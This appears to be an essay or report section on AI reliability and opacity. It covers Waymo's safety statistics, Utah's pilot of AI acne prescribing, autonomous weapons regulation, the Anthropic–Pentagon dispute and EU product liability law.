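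The cars had two crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths, 85% fewer than the roughly 13 expected of human drivers. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of two or fewer such crashes would be about one in 4,500, so luck is a poor explanation. But with so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

A study by the insurer Swiss Re, written with Waymo, used liability claims, which depend on who was to blame. Waymo's cars had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

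Neither study can establish much about deaths. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death. Single events are also hard to interpret. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That death counts against Waymo only if the statistics record involvement rather than blame.

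Deaths may fall in proportion to serious injuries, but machines can turn a minor accident into a severe one in ways that people rarely do. When the Cruise robotaxi mentioned earlier hit a pedestrian in 2023, it stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Fleets are growing quickly enough to settle the question directly. A company whose cars drive 2 million miles a week would take about two years and eight months to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, although its software would change many times in that period.

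A system can have a good average safety record and still repeat the same error. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and the company later issued a recall. No child was hurt, so an overall injury rate would not have revealed the problem.

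For ordinary injuries, then, Waymo's record is an adequate answer to the complaint about reliability for its own cars in the cities where they drive, though their software remains as opaque as before. The record is not evidence that other companies' cars are reliable. Requiring an explanation of the network before any car may drive would not have changed these figures. More suitable remedies are published crash data, limits on where the cars may drive and a prompt response to each repeated error.

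### Utah's prescribing pilot

American law makes opacity a formal criterion for medical software but allows evidence of reliability to make up for it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise doctors are exempt from regulation as medical devices, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. An opaque program loses this exemption. It can still reach the market, though its developer may have to give the regulator evidence that it is safe and effective.

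That rule depends on a doctor reading the explanation. In October 2026 Becker's Hospital Review reported on a pilot in Utah in which there will often be no such doctor. An AI system from Nolla Health is allowed to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it and reviews the next 400 afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

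The American Medical Association had already warned about an earlier Utah pilot, in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions. It said that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients. Its objection concerns reliability and human control, and an error rate can address the concern about reliability. The table shows what the physicians' checks would establish if they found no errors.

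| Prescriptions checked | When the physician checks | Highest error rate consistent with no errors, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Before the patient gets the prescription | 3.0%, or one in 34 |
| 500 | Afterwards, for the last 400 | 0.6%, or one in 167 |

The first stage is a weak test. A system that gets one prescription in 50 wrong has a 13% chance of passing it without an error. The second stage would almost certainly expose that system, but a system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions would have a 61% chance of getting through all 500 without making one. If it then wrote 50,000 prescriptions a year, it would endanger about 50 patients a year.

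These figures also assume that the physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble the first 500. The weekly sample helps check the second assumption, but how much it helps depends on its size. If the error rate rose to 1%, a sample of 20 prescriptions would contain an error in only about 18% of weeks.

The short list of treatments does more for safety than the first 500 cases. The most dangerous common acne drug is isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects. Patients swallow it, so a system restricted to treatments applied to the skin can't prescribe it, however badly it misjudges a case. The worst remaining mistakes are probably prescribing a treatment that irritates the skin or is unsuitable in pregnancy, and failing to recognise that the patient has something other than acne. An error rate of one in 167 may be tolerable for the first kind of mistake but might not be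 for a missed diagnosis, which the list of treatments does nothing to prevent.

Utah has therefore combined a limit on the AI's behaviour with a modest test of its reliability, which is appropriate for acne treatment. The same 500 cases would be far too few for a drug such as warfarin, a blood thinner that can kill at the wrong dose. Requiring the AI to explain each prescription would add little for most patients, who couldn't judge the explanation, but it might help the physicians who review the sample.

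### Weapons that choose their targets

Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report on military AI for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes predictability from understandability, the opposite of opacity. A commander may know from hundreds of trials that a drone turns back when it loses its radio link, without knowing how its software produces that behavior.

The opposite case, a system that is understood but unpredictable, is more troubling. For decades, armies have had weapons that circle over an area and dive at any radar that switches on. An engineer can fully explain how they work, but the person who launches one can't predict which radar it will hit, because that depends on who switches one on and where. Holland Michel's report covers this kind of unpredictability, which comes from the surroundings and affects simple machines as well as those built with machine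 learning.

Explaining a weapon's behaviour does not make it easier to predict where it will strike, but limiting its flying time does. A weapon that flies at 180 kilometres an hour for two hours could strike anywhere within 360 kilometres of its launch point. If it must shut down after ten minutes, the radius falls to 30 kilometres and the area to less than a hundredth of its original size.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has conflated these properties in one demand and separated them in another. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Taken literally, this would ban a weapon with reliably limited effects if nobody could explain its software. The committee's proposals to restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack fit the problem better, and they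 work whether or not the weapon uses machine learning. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, on the ethical ground that a machine should not decide who dies, however reliable it is.

Governments have not agreed on a remedy. According to The Science Diplomat, a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them, and the conference did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

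### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The year's most prominent dispute over military AI also involved other questions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. In a statement in February 2026, its head, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most capable models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to help make the models more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that it is incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would still apply, perhaps more strongly, if the model never made a mistake.

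The Pentagon's stated reason was control. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told officials in a strategy memorandum to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On this view, elected leaders and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier has no right to add conditions. The memorandum contained no argument that language models were reliable enough to fire weapons. Anthropic did not claim that the government had to buy from it.

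The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

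Amodei's claim about reliability is plausible, given how often the best agents still fail at ordinary tasks, but he gives no failure rate for any military use. Such a rate would be hard to measure because, as Jensen pointed out, enemies choose the inputs, so a rate from peacetime trials could be far too low. Still, the party that wants to use a weapon normally has to show that it works. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt.

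Neither side sought a remedy that would supply that evidence. A contract clause limits what the customer has agreed to do, but nothing enforces it at the moment of firing. Excluding one supplier leaves the same question about the next supplier's model. If the government is worried that a company could alter a model during a war, it could largely address this by running a frozen copy on its own machines, although the company would still have shaped the model in training.

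### European law and the proof of fault

People injured by an AI system usually have to prove their case to get compensation, and European lawmakers have long worried that the technology makes this too hard. In a February 2020 white paper, the European Commission listed opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour as features of AI that make it difficult to check whether a system complies with the law. In 2022 it proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm, and order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

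A revised Product Liability Directive remains. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person doesn't have to prove fault, but must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely. The court can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

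National law still allows claims based on fault, for instance against a hospital that used a program carelessly. Each of the four properties makes such a claim harder in a different way.

| Property | Difficulty for the injured person | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The failure may not happen again when an expert repeats the case | Logs and recorded seeds |
| Unpredictability | The company says that nobody could have foreseen the harm | Proof that it could have foreseen harm of that kind |
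| Opacity | Nobody can show what went wrong inside the system | Disclosure and presumptions |
| Unreliability | A high error rate doesn't prove that her own case was an error | Evidence about her case |

A company that could not have predicted a particular failure may still be liable for it, because courts generally ask whether a careful company would have foreseen that kind of harm, and seldom require it to have foreseen the exact event. Uber could not have predicted the particular crash in Tempe, but it could have foreseen one like it, because its operators routinely saw people crossing away from crosswalks. Similarly, a firm that knows its refund agent wrongly refuses 100 customers a day can hardly claim that the refusals were unforeseeable, even if it can't say which customers will be refused.

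Opacity is the more serious obstacle. The directive's presumptions are a suitable remedy because they shift the burden of proof to the company, which has the data. They do not require the company to explain its network, which it may be unable to do.

An expert can often establish a cause without an explanation of that kind, by replaying the event and changing one thing at a time, as with the refund agent's errors. Suppose a self-driving car hits a man at night, but brakes in time when the expert replays the scene with more light. If more light also prevents the collision in similar scenes, she has good evidence that the software failed because of poor light, and the court can ask whether the company should have tested the car at night.
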